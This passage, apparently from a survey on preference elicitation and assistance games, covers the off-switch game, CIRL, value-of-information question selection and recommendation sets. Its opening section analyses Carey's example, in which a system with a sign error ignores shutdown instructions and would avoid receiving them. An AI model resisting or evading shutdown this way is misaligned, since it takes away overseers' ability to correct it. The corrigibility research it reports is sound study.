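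Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can remove the incentive to defer. In the example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the user, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the user either gains 2 or loses 50. A safe alternative is worth 1. The system's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes the action's value 2 + 52θ. The faulty system expects either 2 or 54, both more than the safe alternative's 1, so it takes the action whatever the user recommends.

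The faulty system and θ = 1 coincide 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. Even with the best possible outcomes in all other cases, the average is −1.05. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help. Under the faulty reward function, continuing is better than shutting down whether θ is 0 or 1, so the system can only treat the instruction as a mistake and continues. The theorems about deference don't apply because they assume a correct posterior.

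Hard-coding the system to obey a shutdown instruction fixes this version of the problem. The user can recommend the safe option and then order a shutdown if the system disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the system can avoid receiving the instruction, a faulty system will do so. Giving the system a large reward for shutting down doesn't work either, because a working system will then shut itself down too and achieve nothing.

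Carey concludes that uncertainty about utility can't replace an off switch that works when other parts of the system are faulty. This is a strong objection to relying on deference as the only safeguard, but a weaker one to using it in everyday decisions, where the posterior is often roughly right and the harm from a mistake is much less than 50 times the usual benefit.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later modeled the game as one of incomplete information, in which chance determines the action's utility and only the human learns the result. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this version models irrational people as trying to minimize their own utility, and that its robot never learns from people's preferences. In their version, the user first reports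 preferences between options, and the robot learns a utility function from them. They prove that if the user sometimes errs, the robot will stay under supervision only if it models its uncertainty about the user's utility instead of relying on a single best guess.

Benavoli and colleagues also identify a problem with forcing people to choose. Suppose a traveller can't compare a hotel near their family with one near the sea. If the assistant insists on an answer, the traveller may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An assistant that assumes everyone can rank all options will take the inconsistency as a sign that the traveller's choices are unreliable, which gives it less reason to defer to them. Letting the traveller answer "I can't compare these" would avoid that mistake.

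Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions strict priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task can compensate for ignoring an instruction to stop. The system then doesn't need to calculate whether obeying is worthwhile. To deal with Carey's example, the priority would also have to cover attempts to avoid receiving the instruction.

### Assistance games

In the off-switch game, the user responds to a single proposal, whereas an assistance game allows a longer interaction in which both sides act. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The user and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the user knows. Both know the prior over θ and see each other's actions. The user therefore has a reason to teach the robot about θ, and the robot has a reason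 to learn it, even without a separate reward for teaching or learning.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if the robot weren't there. The paper uses an example about office supplies to show why this can be a mistake. A paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The user makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

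Suppose θ = 0.52 and the robot initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the user acts as if the robot weren't there, they make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers only that θ is above 0.5, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the user instead makes one of each item, worth 1 in total, the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The user loses 0.04 on the items they make but gains 3.2 on the items the robot makes.

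This kind of teaching helps if θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Only 11% of users fall in that range, so the average gain over all users is 0.27, on a baseline of about 69. How much teaching helps in other tasks depends on how often the robot would otherwise misread the user.

Working out the best joint behaviour is difficult. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot needs to track only the state of the world and its posterior over θ, which turns the game into a decision problem for one planner. But the planner has to specify what the user would do under every possible θ. With three user actions and ten possible values of θ, that makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that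 the user knows everything relevant. Its method also works for users who aren't perfectly rational.

### Learning to work together

The user and the assistant may also have to learn what each other's actions mean. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms for this with guaranteed results. The user's preference can change from round to round. In each round, the user sees their current preference and acts, the assistant responds, and both see the reward.

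Over T rounds, the user and assistant together earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). With 16 times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round is about half as large. If the user and assistant agree in advance on a code that links sequences of user actions to assistant strategies, the shortfall grows roughly as √T, and the same increase in rounds cuts the average to about a quarter.

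Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than this 63% in every such game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. Particular games can be much easier.

The guarantee requires the user to follow an algorithm too. This algorithm plans for both sides and rarely changes its plan, which gives the assistant time to learn what each action means. Real users are unlikely to behave like this. The assistant also sees the exact reward after every round, while a hotel assistant would at best get a rating or a complaint.

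*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which the robot can learn the user's goal from a single action. In the paper's example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and each has one block left to place. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

A person who wants the tall shape can start in either position, while a person who wants the wide shape has to start at the side. If the robot's prior probability for the wide shape is b, and it assumes people act as if they were alone, seeing a block at the side raises the probability to 2b / (1 + b). With b = 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, a person who wants the wide shape can't get it, however rational they are.

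The robot can fix this by assuming that the person anticipates its response. Someone who wanted the tall shape would start on top, because that leaves no doubt and they lose nothing by doing it. The robot should therefore conclude from a block at the side that the person wants the wide shape, whatever its prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result if each goal has an action that distinguishes it from the others and the user loses nothing by taking that action. Checking these conditions and computing the robot's response takes about as much computation as solving the task with a known goal.

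Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. But it can misinterpret people who aren't trying to teach it. Suppose, for example, that b = 0.2 and people who want the tall shape start at the side half the time. The ordinary robot builds the wrong shape for the 20% who want the wide one. The robot that expects teaching builds the wrong shape for half of the other 80%, or 40% of everyone. So the method is most promising when users know how the robot will interpret their actions. Its tests used only the simulated block task, so they didn't measure how quickly people would learn this.

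### Proposals that are hard to check

The off-switch game assumes that users can tell whether a proposal is good. A programmer faced with a large rewrite of their code may reject it because checking it would take too long. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, include this in the response model:

Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [gain − ρ × g(d)]))

The gain is how much better the proposal is than the current state, d is the distance between the two, and g(d) is the burden of checking a change of that size. The parameter ρ measures how much the burden matters to this user. A rejection can therefore mean that the user dislikes the proposal or that they find it hard to evaluate, and the assistant updates its beliefs about both.

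A user's response can be most informative about ρ when the user will probably reject the proposal. In one of the paper's examples, β = 1, ρ = 0.5, and a change of size d has gain d and burden d². The user is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at d = 2, but the response is most informative at about d = 3, where the user accepts only 17% of the time. Responses to small changes reveal little because the changes are easy for everyone to check, and responses to very large ones reveal little because almost everyone rejects them.

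Zhu and colleagues built a planner that accounts for how each possible response would change its beliefs and its next proposal. In a simulated task with a high penalty for evaluation, it reached the user's preferred goal in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% and 20.0% for planners that looked only one step ahead and 99% for one given the user's true parameters. When the penalty was lower, the new planner did no better than the one-step planners.

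A second task tested whether the benefit came from looking two steps ahead or from anticipating what the first response would reveal. The full planner succeeded in 81.5% of runs. A planner that looked equally far ahead but didn't anticipate learning succeeded in 55.5%, and a one-step planner succeeded in 55%. The advantage in this task therefore came from anticipating what the first response would reveal.

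All the users were simulated with the same response model that the planner used. In practice, an assistant would also need a good measure of how hard a proposal is to check. A one-line change to a program can be harder to check than a long one if many other parts of the program depend on it.

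## Deciding whether to ask and which question to ask

Perfect knowledge of the traveller's preferences is worth 0.133 in the hotel example, but the assistant can only ask particular questions, and most answers leave some uncertainty. The expected value of information (EVOI) of a question q is the improvement in the final decision that the assistant can expect from the answer:

EVOI(q) = Σᵣ Pr(r | q) × maxₓ EU(x | r) − maxₓ EU(x)

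Here r ranges over the possible answers, and EU(x | r) is the expected utility of option x after the assistant updates on answer r. The last term is the expected utility of choosing immediately.

Suppose the assistant asks "A or B?" and the traveller follows the logit model with β = 5. The two answers are equally likely, and the assistant books whichever option the traveller picks, with an expected utility of 0.681 either way. Without asking, it would book C, with an expected utility of 0.6. The EVOI is therefore 0.081, and the question is worth asking if the time and irritation it causes the traveller reduce utility by less than that.

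The same calculation for "A or C?" shows how much the value of a question depends on the response model.

| Response model | EVOI of "A or B?" | EVOI of "A or C?" |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Logit, β = 5 | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| Logit, β = 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two questions are equally valuable if travellers never make mistakes. With β = 5, "A or C?" loses most of its value because two of the three kinds of traveller see only a small or moderate difference between those hotels and often pick the worse one.

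EVOI can't be negative before costs, but it is zero whenever every possible answer would lead to the same booking. Suppose the traveller has already picked A over B with β = 5, so A now has the highest expected utility, 0.681, and C is second with 0.6. Asking "A or C?" has an EVOI of zero, because even if the traveller picks C, the expected utility of A falls only to 0.606 and the assistant still books A. Asking "A or B?" a second time has an EVOI of 0.023, provided the traveller thinks afresh instead of automatically repeating the first answer.

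### Why looking one question ahead can fail

With β = 1, no single comparison between the three hotels is worth anything. If the traveller picks A over B once, A's expected utility rises only to 0.558, still below C's, so the assistant books C whatever the answer. If the traveller picks A over B twice, with independent errors, A's expected utility rises to 0.610 and the assistant books A. The two answers agree with probability 53%, and the gain when they do is about 0.010, so the pair of questions is worth about 0.005. Three questions are worth 0.016 and five are worth 0.028.

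Suppose each question lowers utility by 0.004. Asking three times lowers it by 0.012, which leaves the assistant with a net gain of about 0.004 on average. An assistant using a myopic rule, which evaluates only one question ahead, never asks the first question because it lowers utility by 0.004 and appears to bring no benefit.

Boutilier avoids this problem by treating the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for acting over several steps when the state is hidden. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The system's actions are its questions and its final decisions, and its observations are the user's answers. Each question q carries a penalty c(q), and a decision ends the process.

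Since the system can't see the state, it chooses actions based on its probability distribution P over utility functions. The value of holding distribution P is

V(P) = max { max_d EU(d, P), max_q [ −c(q) + γ × Σᵣ Pr(r | q, P) × V(Pᵣ) ] }

where d runs over decisions, Pᵣ is the distribution after answer r, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. V appears on both sides, so the value of a question includes the value of any further questions it makes worthwhile. Replacing V(Pᵣ) with the value of deciding straight after the answer turns this back into the myopic rule. The formula also says when to stop, which is as soon as some decision is worth at least as much as the best question.

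### Boutilier's seven-outcome example

Boutilier illustrates the difference with seven outcomes and seven decisions. Six of the outcomes form a ring. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes in the ring, with an average utility of 0.95, and dislikes the other four, with an average utility of 0.05. The system initially assigns equal probability to each of the six pairs the user might love. Six of the decisions are risky, and each leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes in the ring with equal probability. The seventh decision is safe and always leads to the seventh outcome, which has an average utility of 0.75.

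Before any questions, each risky decision has an expected utility of 0.35. Suppose the system asks whether the user values outcome 2 at 0.9 or more, and the user correctly says yes. The loved pair must then be 1 and 2 or 2 and 3. The best risky decision leads either to outcome 2, worth 0.95, or to a neighbour that the user loves with probability one half, worth 0.5 on average. Its expected utility is therefore 0.725, which is below the safe decision's 0.75. After a "no", every risky decision has an expected utility below 0.725, so the myopic rule values every question at zero and takes the safe decision. But after a "yes", a second question would identify the pair and make a risky decision worth 0.95.

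If the user makes no errors, the system can always find the pair in two or three questions, averaging 2.67. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, the plan has a value of about 0.90, compared with 0.75 for deciding immediately. His own system allowed for a 3% error rate, and its sample conversations reached the right decision after two or three questions.

Solving such problems exactly is seldom feasible, because the system must assign a value to every possible distribution over utility functions. Boutilier instead fitted quadratic approximations to the value of each type of question. For a problem with four outcomes, most of the computation was done in advance and took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. The system could then choose its next action in a few hundredths of a second.

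The results were preliminary, and Boutilier acknowledges their weaknesses. The system frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. In the seven-outcome problem, it sometimes asked several more questions about one outcome when it already knew enough to make the best decision. He attributes this to loose approximations, and he added a rule against asking questions whose answers were nearly certain.

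A shortcut in the method probably made matters worse. When the distribution is a mixture of several types of user, the method averages the value that a question would have for each type separately. This overestimates the question's value, because it assumes the system will know the user's type by the time it decides. In the seven-outcome problem, a system that knew the type could get 0.95, so the shortcut values even a useless question at about 0.93, well above the safe decision's 0.75. The shortcut therefore encourages asking without favouring the questions that would identify the pair.

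### The prenatal-testing experiment

An experiment by Chajewska and colleagues suggests that the myopic rule can work well in a realistic problem. A pregnant woman chooses one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities, or no test, and then decides whether to continue the pregnancy. Both tests increase the risk of miscarriage, and the one that is more accurate and available earlier increases it more.

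The model has the 108 outcomes described earlier. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation on the 51 women's utility functions. They estimated the prior from four fifths of the women, tested the method on the rest, and rotated the groups so that every woman was in the test group once. They repeated the tests for each maternal age, which affects the probability of an abnormality.

Each question offers the user a choice between an outcome and a gamble, to find out whether the outcome's utility is above or below some threshold. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, but Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best one always lies where two strategies have the same expected utility. In the hotel example, suppose w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the traveller answers without error. The best threshold is then 0.5, where A and B tie, and asking about it raises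 the expected utility from 0.6 to 0.75.

The table shows the results for two stopping thresholds, with ranges where the averages varied by age.

| | Looser threshold | Tighter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Largest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average utility loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest utility loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

A few answers were enough because most of the 108 utilities had little effect on which strategy was best. Tightening the threshold roughly doubled the number of questions and cut the largest loss by more than two thirds, which seems worthwhile for a decision this serious.

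The answers came from the women's recorded utilities, so they contained no new mistakes. Real answers would be less reliable, but perhaps not by much. The first question was on average 0.41 away from the woman's point of indifference, and the average distance over 20 questions was 0.21. People find such questions easier than nearly even choices. The usual interview method leads to nearly even choices because it adjusts the gamble until the person changes their mind.

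### When to stop asking

Chajewska and colleagues' system stops asking questions when the expected decision loss falls below a preset threshold. To estimate the loss, it draws many utility functions from the posterior, finds the best strategy for each, and averages how much worse the current recommendation would be. In their experiment, this estimate was usually higher than the actual loss, so the system tended to ask too many.

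The rule ignores the cost of a question. A remaining loss of 0.05 might justify another question about a medical decision, where the utility scale covers outcomes that affect much of a person's life, but not about a hotel. The myopic alternative, which stops when no question has an EVOI above its cost, accounts for cost but stops too early in the β = 1 example.

The assistant can often use EVOI and expected loss to decide whether to ask a question without planning the whole conversation. If any question's EVOI exceeds its cost, the assistant should ask a question, because asking that one and then deciding is better than deciding now. If the expected loss is below the lowest cost of any question, it should stop asking, because even perfect knowledge would gain less than one question costs. It needs to plan further ahead only in the remaining cases. One of these is the hotel example with β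 = 1 and a cost of 0.004, where the expected loss is 0.133 but every question on its own has an EVOI of zero.

### Information gain

Many systems choose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in the entropy of the distribution over utility functions. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities and 1.58 bits for the three kinds of traveller. Information gain has a convenient second form:

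information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer for a known user

The best question is therefore one whose answer the system can't predict, but which any particular user would answer consistently. With β = 5, "A or B?" gives 0.48 bits and "A or C?" gives 0.20 bits, so "A or B?" is the better question by information gain as well as by EVOI.

The two measures can also disagree completely, as Howard's criticism of Shannon's measure suggests. Suppose all three hotels have the same breakfast, and half of travellers like it while half dislike it. An error-free answer about breakfast gives one bit of information but can't affect the booking. A designer could fix this by counting only information about w. But suppose w is 0.2 with probability 0.1, and 0.7 or 0.9 with probability 0.45 each. The assistant would book A, with an expected utility of 0.74. It can ask one of two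 questions, and the traveller will answer correctly.

| Question | Information gain | Booking after "yes" | Booking after "no" | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is w above 0.8? | 0.99 bits | A | A | 0 |
| Is w above 0.5? | 0.47 bits | A | B | 0.06 |

The first question gives twice as much information, all of it about the relevant weight, but the assistant will book A whatever the answer. The second question usually confirms what the assistant already believed, but one time in ten it prevents a booking that would leave the traveller 0.6 worse off.

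Information gain has an advantage when EVOI stays at zero. In Boutilier's seven-outcome problem, any first question about one of the six risky outcomes gives 0.92 bits, so a system maximizing information gain would start asking and soon find the pair. It would also keep asking about the hotels when β = 1. But it would need a separate stopping rule, because bits can't be compared directly with the traveller's time.

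If the goal is to reduce entropy, looking one step ahead can be enough. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) proves that choosing the most informative question each time gives the greatest total reduction over a whole series of questions, under certain assumptions about errors. The main assumption is that the chance of a mistake depends only on which option is best, not on how close the options are. If users pick the better of two options 90% of the time, each question can give at most 0.53 bits, and the system achieves this by asking questions where each option is equally likely to be the better one. The logit model breaks this assumption because it makes mistakes more likely when the options are close in utility, as they may often be in such questions.

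Pallone and colleagues also tested the method on simulated readers choosing among 13,108 physics papers. They compared information gain with a rule that directly minimizes errors in predicting which of two randomly selected papers a reader would choose. Each rule did slightly better on its own measure. Information gain required much less computation, so with the same computing resources they could search pairs drawn from 149 papers, compared with 15 for the other rule.

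This is good evidence that choosing questions by information gain can reveal a person's general tastes. It is weaker evidence that it improves decisions about what to recommend, because random pairs include many papers that a recommender would never suggest. Pallone and colleagues also warn against using information gain to decide how many options to show. Larger sets score higher in their model because it assumes that the error rate stays the same as options are added, but real people may be overwhelmed. Even in the simulations, when users made many errors, the system learned almost nothing from questions with three options, and pairs were more reliable.

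### Uncertainty sampling, the knowledge gradient and qEUBO

Uncertainty sampling selects the question whose answer is hardest to predict. It uses only the first term of the information-gain formula, so it doesn't distinguish uncertainty about the user's preferences from the user's own indifference. A choice between two identical hotels would rank at the top, although the traveller can only answer at random.

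The knowledge gradient comes from Bayesian optimization, the search for the best setting of something that takes a lot of time or money to test. It is the expected increase in the highest estimated utility after one more observation. It equals myopic EVOI when the system ends by picking the option with the highest estimate. The main difficulty is computing it, because the system has to search for the best option again under each possible answer. The exact formula described earlier for the effect of a comparison speeds up the update, but the system still has to do this search.

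Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, propose a simpler score called the expected utility of the best option (EUBO):

EUBO(x, y) = E[ max(u(x), u(y)) ]

The expected utility of the best option (EUBO) is the average utility of whichever of the two options the user really prefers, so no second search is needed. In the hotel example, it is 0.70 for A and B and 0.67 for each of the other pairs. Lin and colleagues prove that if users make no errors, a pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest one-step value of information. This is one case of a wider connection between good questions and good recommendations. If users perceive each utility with a random error of standard deviation λ, the value of the pair chosen by maximizing EUBO is at most 0.43λ below the best that error-free answers could provide.

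qEUBO extends the score to a set of q options by averaging the utility of the best one in the set. It has no exact formula, so the system estimates it by sampling.

Both scores leave out the user's errors, and this can change which question is chosen. Wu and Gardner show that EUBO tends to pick two options close together near the estimated best. This works well if the user can reliably tell them apart. When comparisons are noisy, the answer to such a question is nearly random, and the exact knowledge gradient spreads the two options out around the estimated best. In the hotel table, ignoring errors would also hide the large advantage of "A or B?" over "A or C?".

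### How the rules compare in tests

Lin and colleagues tested EUBO on simulated decision-makers who chose the worse option 10% of the time. The tasks included designing a vehicle for safety, where each design has several measured outcomes and the system must learn how the decision-maker trades them off. When questions were limited to outcomes that a real design could plausibly achieve, EUBO did at least as well as every alternative, and information gain came close. When EUBO searched over all combinations of outcomes, some of the questions involved combinations that no design could produce, and it tended to do worse. In these tests, limiting questions to plausible outcomes mattered at least as much as the choice between EUBO and information gain. This fits the earlier finding that CAPE gained more from its prior than from choosing questions adaptively.

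Training a reward model for a language model poses a different problem, because no single decision determines which comparisons matter. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) aim to predict the preferred response in every available pair. Older methods often ask about the pairs with the widest confidence intervals, but Zhao and Jun point out that width alone is misleading. If the estimated difference between two responses is 2, give or take 1.5, the first is almost certainly better and another label would add little. If the difference is 0.1, give or take 0.5, the interval is narrower, but it is still unclear which response is better.

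Their rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated difference|

This is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second, so the system asks about the second. In a theoretical example with d unrelated comparisons, all but one have a clear winner, and the remaining one has a small difference ε. A width-based rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels because it keeps asking about every pair equally, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

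Zhao and Jun also compared the rule with five other methods on a public dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless responses. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule predicted people's choices best. D-optimal design, which picks comparisons to shrink the overall region of plausible parameters, did well early but then improved slowly. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up. In another test, Zhao and Jun used each trained reward model to pick the best of eight responses to a prompt, and used two other reward models to evaluate the picks. The results favoured their rule over all five methods, but some of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

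This rule would often lead a hotel assistant to ask the wrong questions. It directs the most questions to near-ties, where the assistant loses almost nothing by choosing the slightly worse hotel. In the theoretical example, about half of the 200 labels would go towards settling a difference of 0.1. Those labels are useful for a reward model that has to rank every pair correctly, but their EVOI would be low.

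### Questions that cost more at some times than others

So far, each question has had a fixed cost. Chajewska and colleagues suggested that a question should cost more when it is near the person's point of indifference, and less when it is the second in a row about the same outcome. *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems* (Perrault and Boutilier, 2019) makes both the cost of a question and the reliability of the answer depend on what the user has recently experienced. For example, people can compare two summer temperatures more easily in summer than in winter.

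Their system controls a home's heating and cooling as electricity prices change. It asks questions such as how much money the user would need to save to accept a temperature one degree higher for an hour. In their model, a question burdens the user less and gets a more accurate answer if the two situations it compares both resemble the present or the recent past. Comparing very similar situations is more of a burden because the user can barely tell them apart. Every question also imposes a minimum burden because it interrupts the user.

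Each hour, the system considers asking one question that compares the likely results of its best and second-best actions. It samples ten possible answers, finds the best heating plan for each, and asks only if the average improvement exceeds the cost of asking. Perrault and Boutilier tested this for 1,000 simulated hours, using weather data from Austin, Texas, and randomly generated users. The rewards below are in dollars, minus the cost of questions.

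| Strategy | Total reward | Reward with later hours discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Ask if EVOI exceeds the cost | 892 | 64.6 |
| Ask every hour for the first 200 hours | 861 | 55.0 |
| Ask every hour | 664 | 48.0 |
| Never ask or adjust the temperature | 514 | 57.3 |
| Know the user's utility from the start | 1,248 | 124.6 |

The EVOI system asked roughly 180 questions, at a total cost of $58, compared with $348 for asking every hour. Its heating plans were slightly worse, but the savings outweighed this. Each question cost nearly as much as when asking every hour, so the system gained mainly by skipping questions with little value. Asking 200 questions at the start was almost as good in total, but with discounting it was worse than doing nothing, because users paid for the questions long before receiving most of the benefit.

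In a second test, the season changed from winter to summer after 500 hours and back to winter after another 500. The EVOI system asked more questions when summer began, because its knowledge of winter preferences was of limited use. It did not ask more when winter returned. Systems limited to 250 questions had used them all halfway through the first winter and did badly in summer. This strongly supports recalculating the value of a question as circumstances change, although the users and their annoyance at being asked were simulated. A real assistant would have to estimate how annoying its questions are.

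When the user has set aside a fixed amount of time, it can be better to divide a question's value by the time it takes than to subtract the time. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) uses division to choose between asking an expert to compare two designs and testing a design directly. Suppose a short question is worth 0.02 and takes time worth 0.002, while a long interview is worth 0.06 and takes time worth 0.03. Subtraction favours the interview, with a net value of 0.03 compared with 0.018, whereas division favours the question, with a ratio of 10 compared with 2. In the time one interview takes, the assistant could ask 15 short questions, which would be more useful unless their value fell quickly.

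On standard test functions, Haltia and colleagues' method used many comparisons when each took little of the budget, and fell back on direct tests when comparisons took too much of it or were unreliable. However, the method continues until the budget runs out, so an assistant with no fixed budget still has to compare the EVOI with the cost of asking to decide whether to ask.

If a question is easier to answer after a relevant experience, the assistant has a reason to arrange that experience first. Perrault and Boutilier describe a case in which only one of many states is rewarding, and the system can ask which one only after incurring a penalty to move to a special state. The best plan can be to go there just to ask. A travel assistant could similarly book one night in a cheap, remote hotel before a long stay, then ask how the traveller liked it. The heating system's rule would never lead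 to such a plan, because it evaluates only the question the system could ask now.

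## Learning while recommending: sets of options and repeated choices

An assistant can learn about a user from their response to a recommendation, without asking a separate question. But it may learn nothing from the recommendation that is best for the user now. In the hotel example, the assistant learns nothing about w by booking C, and booking A or B to learn more would lower the expected utility of this trip by 0.1. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploitation (using what the system already knows) and exploration (trying options in order to learn).

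The conflict nearly disappears when the system can show several options and the user picks one, but it returns when the system recommends only one option at a time.

### Sets that also work as questions

Suppose the assistant shows the traveller two hotels and books whichever one they pick. If the traveller always picks the better hotel, a pair's value is its EUBO, which is 0.7 for A and B and 0.667 for A and C. The best pair leaves out C, even though C is the best single hotel. An assistant that showed the two hotels with the highest expected utilities would include C and do worse.

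A recommended pair of hotels is also a choice query. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved that the best set of k options to recommend is also a choice query of size k with the highest EVOI, looking one question ahead. The result holds for any prior and any form of utility function, as long as users make no mistakes.

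The proof turns a question into a set of recommendations. Suppose the assistant asks "A or C?" before booking. If the traveller picks A, w must be 0.8, and the assistant books A. If the traveller picks C, w is 0.2 or 0.5. B has an expected utility of 0.65 and C has 0.6, so the assistant books B. The average utility with this question is (0.8 + 0.65 + 0.65) / 3 = 0.7, and the two possible bookings, A and B, form a new pair.

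Now suppose the assistant skips the question and shows the new pair. The traveller can always take the hotel the assistant would have booked, and may prefer the other one, so showing the new pair is worth at least as much as asking about the old one. This means no question can be worth more than the best set of recommendations. Asking about a set is also always worth at least as much as showing it, because the assistant can book whatever the traveller picks. The best set to show is therefore also a best question, with the same value.

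The reverse doesn't hold, because "A or B?" and "A or C?" both have a value of 0.7 as questions, but A and C are worth less as recommendations than A and B. Viappiani and Boutilier also point out that a question about hypothetical options can't be better than the best question about real ones.

### Finding a good set

With 187 options there are about 1.8 billion sets of five, so checking them all is rarely practical. A greedy algorithm starts with the best single option and repeatedly adds the one that improves the set most. In the hotel example, it picks C and then A or B, which gives 0.667, or 95% of the best value. For error-free users, a greedy set of k options has at least 1 − ((k − 1) / k)ᵏ of the best set's value. This bound is 75% for pairs and never falls below 63%.

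The guarantee depends on diminishing returns. Adding B to {A} raises the set's value by 0.2, while adding B to {A, C} raises it by only 0.067.

Query iteration repeats the replacement step from the proof until the set stops changing. It has no comparable guarantee and can get stuck. For example, if it starts with C alone, it stays there. Viappiani and Boutilier avoid this by starting with the option with the highest expected utility, then adding the best option under each of a few utility functions drawn from the posterior.

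The greedy algorithm and query iteration are much faster than exact search. For a dataset of 506 options, Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, report that exact search took two weeks over questions and two days over recommendation sets. The greedy algorithm took 0.93 seconds and query iteration took 0.05 seconds.

### Users who pick the wrong option

Mistakes lower the value of a set because the user may end up with the worse option. In this table, "shown" means the assistant books whatever the traveller picks, and "asked" means it uses the traveller's answer to choose among all three hotels.

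| Response model | A and B, shown | A and B, asked | A and C, shown | A and C, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| Logit, β = 5 | 0.681 | 0.681 | 0.620 | 0.622 |
| Logit, β = 1 | 0.558 | 0.600 | 0.567 | 0.600 |

At β = 5, A and B are still the best pair for both purposes. At β = 1, users choose so carelessly that showing them any pair is worse than booking C, which is worth 0.6, and the assistant should show only C.

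The equivalence still holds under the constant-error model if the system may show fewer than k options, but it holds only approximately under the logit model. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the best set to show is worth at most 0.28/β less than the best question about two options. The gap is limited because users make a mistake less often when it would lose them more utility. The expected loss is greatest when two options differ in utility by 1.28/β, where the user picks the worse one 22% of the time.

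At β = 5 the limit is 0.056, which is a useful guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1. At β = 1 it is 0.28, more than twice the value of perfect knowledge in the hotel example. The best options to show may then not make the best question. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples with β = 1, the best pair to show had an EVOI of 0.005, compared with 0.020 for the best question.

They tested the algorithms on simulated users looking for student accommodation among 187 rentals. When users compared pairs without error, the greedy algorithm did almost as well as exact search and found the best rental in roughly 10 to 15 rounds. With sets of three, it needed five rounds at β = 20 and about 12 at β = 5. Showing the three rentals with the highest expected utilities did poorly in the early rounds. On the dataset of 506 Boston houses, the greedy algorithm sometimes got stuck on a suboptimal house when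 users were noisy, and query iteration did better although it has no guarantees.

### What the equivalence leaves out

The theorem applies only when planning one question ahead. In Boutilier's seven-outcome problem, the best pair to show is the safe decision and any risky one, which gives an expected utility of about 0.78. But each such pair tests for only one of the six user types, so showing these pairs until the system knows the user's type takes 3.33 rounds on average, compared with 2.67 for the plan described earlier.

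The theorem also assumes that the user examines every option. If more than a quarter of travellers look only at the first hotel on the list, showing C followed by A is better than showing A followed by B, because C is the safer hotel for someone who won't look further. The assistant must also allow for these travellers when it updates, or it will treat their picks as evidence that they preferred the first hotel to the second.

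### Designing questions for large catalogues

Even the greedy algorithm must search the whole catalogue for each option it adds. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) avoids most of this work by letting the options in a question vary continuously. The method represents each item as a list of numbers, such as a hotel's price and location scores, and draws a sample of utility functions from the posterior. Under the logit model, a small change in an item's numbers causes a small change in the value of the question, so the method can improve the question by gradient ascent, moving the numbers in the direction that raises the value fastest.

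The result may be a comparison between two hotels that don't exist. The method therefore finishes with one step of query iteration, which replaces each imaginary item with the real item that would be the best recommendation if the user chose the imaginary one.

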